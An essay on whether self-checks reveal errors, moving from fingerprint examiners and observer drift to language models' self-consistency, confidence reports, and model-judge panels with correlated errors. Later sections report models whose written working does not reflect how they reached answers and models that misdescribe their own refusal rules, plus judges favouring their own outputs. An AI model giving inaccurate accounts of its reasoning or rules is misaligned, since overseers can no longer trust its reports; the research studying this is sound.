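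Because the researchers knew where the prints came from, they could also measure how many errors a second look would catch. They gave examiners 226 pairs that the same examiners had wrongly excluded, and the examiners repeated the mistake on 68 of them (30%). The researchers estimated that a different examiner would have made it 19% of the time. If examiners rechecked all their own exclusions, the rate of wrong exclusions among pairs from the same finger would fall from 8.8% to about 2.7%, or to about 1.7% if a colleague rechecked them without knowing the first answer.

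Self-checking removed most of these errors, and a colleague's check would have removed somewhat more. Ulery and colleagues explain that the most error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the examiner who made a given mistake. As with the clerk's repeated passes, repeating a check catches slips better than settled misjudgements. But a colleague who makes the same mistake appears to confirm the original decision, which leaves nobody with a reason to look again.

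*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a similar test on a small scale. Two people labelled sentences from research papers, marking, among other things, whether they found each one annoying. The researchers hid 80 repeated sentences among the rest. The first person kept her label for 61 of them and the second for 67, and for both, changes to and from "annoying" were roughly balanced. Yet the second person called 5.6% of recent sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which she labelled on a different day, though her rate was steady within each batch.

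Her standard had probably moved between the two batches, but 80 repeated sentences were too few to show it. Only two changed to "annoying", and none changed from it. The researchers had analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, so her knowledge of the results may have influenced her. The share of sentences she labelled "annoying" was a better sign of the change than her agreement with her earlier labels, though that share can also rise because the sentences really are more annoying.

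A decline is easier to see when the correct answers are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who had each labelled 200 photographs by what they showed, such as a cat or a lorry. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Some of the 18 had also failed simple attention checks, while others had passed them and got worse gradually. Tiredness may explain the decline better than a change in their standards for each label, but accuracy alone doesn't show which caused it.

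### Observer drift

Behavioural psychologists need observers who apply the same definitions for months. An observer might watch recordings of a classroom and note whether a child was paying attention in each ten-second interval. If her idea of attention loosens over a term, which researchers call observer drift, the child will seem to improve without having changed.

Careful training at the start doesn't rule out drift. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, observers first scored recordings that experienced colleagues had already scored. All of them reached the required 0.9 on a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Later, a second observer scored ten randomly chosen recordings without knowing the first observer's scores. The comparison showed that the person scoring brushing movements had drifted.

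How quickly standards drift seems to vary. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports that Cobb and colleagues, who studied a system for recording athletes' behaviour, found drift when they retested observers after one and four weeks. The volleyball study found hardly any over nine months. This may be because its categories, which concern skills and phases of play, are easier to define than an athlete's behaviour, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be confident.

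The second observer in the toothbrushing study could reveal the drift only because he or she hadn't drifted the same way. Since the 1970s, psychologists have worried that observers who work together will drift together, settling doubtful cases alike as they move away from the written definition. They call this consensual drift. Research in that decade found that observers who regularly scored together agreed better with one another than with observers from other groups who used the same definitions. At least some of the groups must have developed their own version of the rule, and their members couldn't have discovered this by comparing scores with one another.

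Suppose two observers score 100 intervals of play for hitting, defined as any blow with the hand. Twenty intervals contain a blow, but in eight of them it is only a playful tap. At first both observers count the taps, but after a month neither does. They now record hitting in the same 12 intervals and agree on all 100, so the kappa between them is 1. Their scores match the correct ones in 92 intervals, but they miss 40% of the intervals that contain a blow, and their kappa with the correct scores is 0.71. McDowell objects that agreement among the members of a community can't show that they are all right. This is an ordinary risk for observers, and they can check for it by comparing their scores with a recording that has already been scored correctly.

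Researchers use several precautions, and they guard against different things:

- In *Using Progressive Muscle Relaxation to Increase Academic Engagement for Elementary School Students*, every data sheet had the definition of engagement at the top. This helps an observer who has forgotten the definition, but less if she has begun to read it differently.
- The researchers who tested the scheme for people and animals had observers score 30 recordings and then score them again two weeks later. An observer can discover in this way that she has changed in those two weeks, but not that she had already changed before them.
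- In *Investigating the Impact of AI-Supported Self-Coaching as a Professional Development Model*, a study of teachers, a second observer scored at least 30% of the sessions. The first observer didn't know which sessions these would be, so she couldn't take special care only when somebody was checking.
- The same study trained its observers on examples that an expert had scored, and retrained them when necessary. Such examples can expose a drift that two observers share, provided that the observers return to them after the study has begun.

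These studies used the precautions to protect research on other subjects. They didn't compare observers who had them with observers who didn't, so they illustrate good practice but don't show how much each precaution helps. The main argument for recordings with fixed scores is that the scores can't drift along with the observers. An observer working alone could use them too, and could make them herself at the start, before her standard had time to move. They would help her check whether her scoring had changed, but not whether she had misunderstood the rules from the start, because the fixed scores would contain the same misunderstanding. She would also need recordings with enough borderline behaviour. For example, two observers who had stopped counting taps would still match the fixed scores perfectly on a recording that contained only hard blows.

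## Does a language model's verdict on its own consistency need outside evaluation?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Companies use language models to mark answers, label data and enforce policies, and often ask a model to check its own work. Unlike an examiner, a model can't drift between May and June unless someone changes its weights, the numbers set in training. But its output is partly random, so it may answer the same question differently a minute later. It may also apply a rule well to short inputs and badly to long ones.

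### Adding longer numbers

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) treats a model's training data much like the exercise book of Kripke's schoolgirl, in that both fit more than one rule. The researchers trained several models on numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94% of new sums right within that range. It got 0.1% right with numbers of 16 or 17 digits, and none right with 18 or 19.

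Larger models also failed when the prompt gave them the procedure for column addition: add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits and repeat. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 to 0.

The researchers found the same pattern with the word "all" when they asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. It did better on short and medium sequences when the prompt told it to scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. When they trained small models on each step of the scan, accuracy still collapsed, but at longer sequence lengths.

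The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode and gave none of the models a calculator, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. They also admit that a longer sum tests whether a model can represent a long number as well as whether it can add. Similarly, a person can lose her place in a 35-digit sum and still mean addition.

The collapse doesn't prove the sceptic right either, because a quadder reliably answers 5, while nothing suggests that the models' wrong answers follow another rule. We call them errors only because we wanted addition, as with Kripke's machine that fell from the sky. Barman and colleagues use the sceptic's argument against ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. But the argument also applies to their own tests, because the sceptic can always place the departure from addition just beyond the longest sum tested.

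They also contrast speakers with models. On Kripke's account, a continuing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is checked only against a "frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". Like the examiner's written instruction, a frozen record can't drift, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody foresaw. The contrast is also weaker once a model is in use, because its users object to its answers and its developers can retrain it.

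### Conforming to a rule and following one

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would say that Qwen wasn't following the rule for addition even when it got the sums right. On his view, a machine can produce results that match arithmetic without following its rules, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate one's performance, correct it and demand reasons for it. Only the people who receive a language model's output decide whether it is correct, and only they are accountable for it. Fenoglio thinks no behavioural evidence could show otherwise, because he is asking about the model's position in a practice, not its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

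This is a version of the community view and has the same difficulties. Fenoglio relies on Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system settles which continuation is correct. Many philosophers reject that claim about people, and if they are right, we seem to have little reason to accept it about machines.

A better reply accepts that rules need a practice but holds that models can be part of it. In Kripke's solution, Jones risks only that others will stop trusting him with sums, and people can stop trusting a model too. Fenoglio could answer that losing their trust means nothing to the model, so it isn't really accountable to anyone. But the grocer's customer needed to know whether she could rely on his sums, and she needs to know the same about a model.

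Two other works support this reply, though neither is about Kripke. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) argue that understanding depends on how a system is organised and connected to the world, not on what it is made of. They think a machine could come to use symbols meaningfully by interacting with a community of symbol users. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of simple agents that started without a language. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's to do the task. The agents developed signals for their states and a way to detect when the signal echoed back differed from the one they had set out to send. Fenoglio could object that the standard was the researchers' because they chose the task. But the agents could still be following that standard, just as Wittgenstein's pupil can follow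 the order "+2" even though the teacher chose it.

We can find out how good a model's self-checks are without settling this dispute. If a hospital tells a model to flag every letter that mentions an allergy, the hospital's instruction determines which flags are right. Fenoglio considers the model's verdict on its own flags just more output for people to assess. Someone who thinks the verdict is a real judgement will still want to know how often it is correct.

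### Asking the same question many times

The simplest self-check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see whether its answers agree. AI researchers call this self-consistency and usually take the most common answer. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), when Wang and colleagues introduced the method, it raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. It worked because the model tended to make different mistakes on different attempts, so the wrong answers rarely outvoted the right one.

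Voting among repeated answers removes slips but not misreadings, as with the clerk's repeated passes through her forms, and later studies found that many of the mistakes models make are misreadings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gave a small model, Gemma 3 4B, ten attempts at each of 2,000 questions. The model got 48% of them right every time and 36% wrong every time, so a vote could make a difference on only the remaining 16%.

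Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent less often, in 62% of cases, but its consistent answers were also wrong less often, at 36%.

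The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which versions of the models they used. But when Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, without being more accurate. An exploratory check on three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. Still, in every comparison, answers with more agreement tended to be right more often, though the relationship was weak.

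Other studies look for mistakes that can't be found by checking whether a model repeats its answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model repeats it in all of fifteen further attempts, even if the wording changes. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured ten kinds of consistency in answers to financial questions. Of all the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in more than three quarters of those the model gave the same answer every time.

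Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer have changed what repetition can show. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model made eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems in both modes. Althoubi then calculated how likely two wrong answers to the same problem were to match. If a model gets a problem wrong five times, for example, and four of those answers are identical, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

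(4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

With reasoning on, this probability was higher in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. The models were also wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the main set of mathematics problems, voting recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning therefore makes a model more accurate, but when the model is wrong, its agreement with itself is a less reliable sign of the error.

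An agent can do better by varying the question, as the self-testing programs did. The right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on the order of the options, so a model can shuffle them and compare its answers without an answer key. Althoubi reports that when Ding tried this, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had evidently come from a preference for certain positions rather than certain answers. Shuffling won't expose a misconception, though, because the model can choose the same wrong answer wherever it appears.

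High agreement can also hide a lot of inconsistency when most cases are easy. In *CompOrca* (2026), a model judged five times whether each response in a large set of training examples complied with its instruction. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of the examples. But each pass marked only about 3% as non-compliant, so two passes would have agreed on about 94% by chance. Only 1.28% of the examples were marked non-compliant on all five passes, so more than half of those marked on any one pass were not marked on at least one other. The repetition was useful here because it showed that a single pass was unreliable on the cases that mattered.

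### Asking the model about itself

We can show a model its own answer and ask whether it is correct, instead of repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree. Ding compared self-critique with agreement on 50 science questions. The probability that GPT-4.1 mini assigned to its answer being true had a correlation of 0.19 with whether the answer was right, compared with 0.31 for agreement. Fifty questions are too few to show which method is better, or even that self-critique was useful at all. The same model produced and judged each answer, so whatever caused an error in the answer could easily cause an error in the judgment too.

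We can also ask a model how confident it is. Gemma 3 4B got 57% of one set of questions right but reported confidence at the top of its scale for nearly 98% of them. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, Gemma reported higher confidence in the right answer 55.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, reached 80.5% on the same measure. So Gemma's internal state contained information about its mistakes that its reports didn't include. Gemma 3 4B is a small model, and larger ones may report their confidence better.

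Internal signals still have to be checked against an outside standard, because somebody has to find out what each signal means. One signal Althoubi tested was the probability a model assigned to its own answer. In the smaller Qwen model, a high probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when reasoning was on, even though the weights were identical. The only way to find out how to read this signal is to compare the model's answers with correct ones.

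Fenoglio describes studies of introspection in which researchers trained models to behave in a particular way and found that the models could then describe that behaviour. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and tested whether this changed the model's reports about itself. The models showed some functional awareness of their states, but this awareness was very unreliable and depended on context.

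Fenoglio replies that these results show only that a model's states cause its reports, not that the model has committed itself to anything. Fenoglio may be right about commitment, but the reports can still be useful. A driver can rely on a petrol gauge, which makes no commitments either, once somebody has checked it against the tank. Lindsey could check the model's reports in a similar way because the experimenter knew which concept the model was supposed to notice.

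### What models say they do

A model's description of its rule may also differ from the way it applies the rule. Barman and colleagues asked models to write general formulas for school mathematics problems, then gave each model its own formulas with new numbers to put into them. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It then got 181 of these right with ordinary numbers but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. Checking only the formulas would not have revealed this drop.

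In the addition experiment, the prompt asked Qwen3-32B to write down the state of the calculation after every step, so the researchers could check whether it had used the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct sums of five-digit numbers came with correct working. When asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, it gave the right answer, 96,460, but its written steps led to 100,000. It had apparently reached the answer some other way, so the written working was a poor record of how it had added, although an examiner might well have accepted it as an explanation.

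Some researchers have tested rules that models state for themselves. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models when they would refuse requests in 45 categories of harm, and classified the answers by whether the model claimed to refuse always or allowed exceptions. The models then received test requests in new conversations, without a reminder of what they had said. A program compared their responses with their stated rules:

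| Model | Categories in which it claimed always to refuse | Average match between rule and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 |

For example, DeepSeek said it would refuse every request for religious proselytising, but complied with the ones it got. The reasoning model, o4-mini, matched its rules best, but it gave no testable rule for 13 of the categories, and Mittal left those out of its score.

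Mittal's exact numbers may be somewhat inaccurate. The first test for a refusal was a list of 48 phrases, so a long reply that refused in other words would count as compliance. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models in the study, classified the stated rules and judged the ambiguous replies, so it helped to assess itself. Mittal chose it because it was supposedly external to those four.

A mismatch also doesn't show whether DeepSeek broke a rule it had or wrongly described itself as having one. A similar doubt arises with an examiner who says she ignores handwriting but gives neat scripts higher marks. If the exam board told her to ignore handwriting, she has probably misapplied a rule. If she came up with the description only when somebody asked, she may not know how she marks.

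Even so, this kind of check can show that the agent running it is inconsistent, which makes it better than Roxanne's readings of her petrol gauge. A model could in principle compare its statements and responses without outside help. But Mittal's experiment didn't test whether any of the models would detect the mismatch, and a model that stated no clear rule would have nothing to compare its responses with.

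### When the outside evaluator is another model

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so companies often use a second model, or a panel of them, to check the first. A panel is useful if its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on some tests, models agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time.

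Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5.

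Kohli calculated that if the nine model judges had erred independently, at their actual individual rates, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The majority was in fact right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79 effective judges. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority human answer was also treated as the correct one. McDowell would ask whether all hundred people could be wrong, and it isn't clear what would show that they were wrong on this task.

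Choosing more varied models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that using models from different companies, changing the prompt or changing the random starting point of training didn't remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in that starting point had more correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models did on average (0.24). So a copy of the same model seems to be the worst choice of outside evaluator, but a model from another company isn't independent either.

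A majority vote may do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of them, but using that would have required knowing which model to believe on each question.

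Judges can also favour answers like their own. Ding cites earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models tend to prefer their own outputs. This is a different problem from shared mistakes. A judge without this bias could still accept another model's wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

When two models disagree, we still have to find out which one to believe. In the *CompOrca* study, a second model reviewed 2,000 examples that the first had marked as non-compliant on all five passes, and agreed with only 19.5% of those marks. Many of the disputed responses said that the provided text didn't support an answer. The second model usually counted these as compliant, so the two models seem to have interpreted the rule differently. On 450 examples that people had also labeled, the second model agreed with the people about half the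 time and caught only 8.7% of the responses they had marked as non-compliant.

### Answer keys, programs and people

The people's labels showed the researchers how those people interpreted their own rule, which a third model's labels might not have shown. Human reviewers can drift too, as Levari's students did. But if a company wrote the rule, its staff can explain what they meant by it, or decide a case they hadn't considered.

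An answer key records such judgements in advance. Without one, Ding couldn't have discovered that nearly half of GPT-4.1's confident answers were wrong. But a model can get the right answer without applying the rule, and an answer key can't detect this. Barman and colleagues gave models 500 yes-or-no geometry problems and stated the rule for solving each one. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, not much better than guessing. When the researchers checked its working with exact arithmetic, they found a sound derivation for only 17.6%.

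A program can check each step in this way, and it can generate as many new sums as we like, so a model can't pass by memorizing the answers. This makes it the most demanding of these checks where available, but someone must first write the rule as a program. That is easy for addition and much harder for a policy on harmful requests. If the programmer has misunderstood the policy, the program will consistently enforce the misunderstanding.

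It would be reasonable to use checks that take fewer resources to decide where to apply more demanding ones. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes something like this for panels of models that judge factual claims without consulting sources. The judges may all miss the same false claim, so the system identifies the approvals most at risk of a shared mistake and sends them to be checked against evidence. It can't select them by disagreement alone, because the judges may be unanimous in their worst mistakes.

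There is also a limit to how much human work a model judge can save. Kohli reports a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's biases can reduce the number of correctly labelled examples we need by more than half. If we would need 1,000 examples to measure a model's accuracy without a judge, we would still need at least 500 with such a judge. This limit applies to a model that judges itself, because it is exactly as capable as the model it evaluates.
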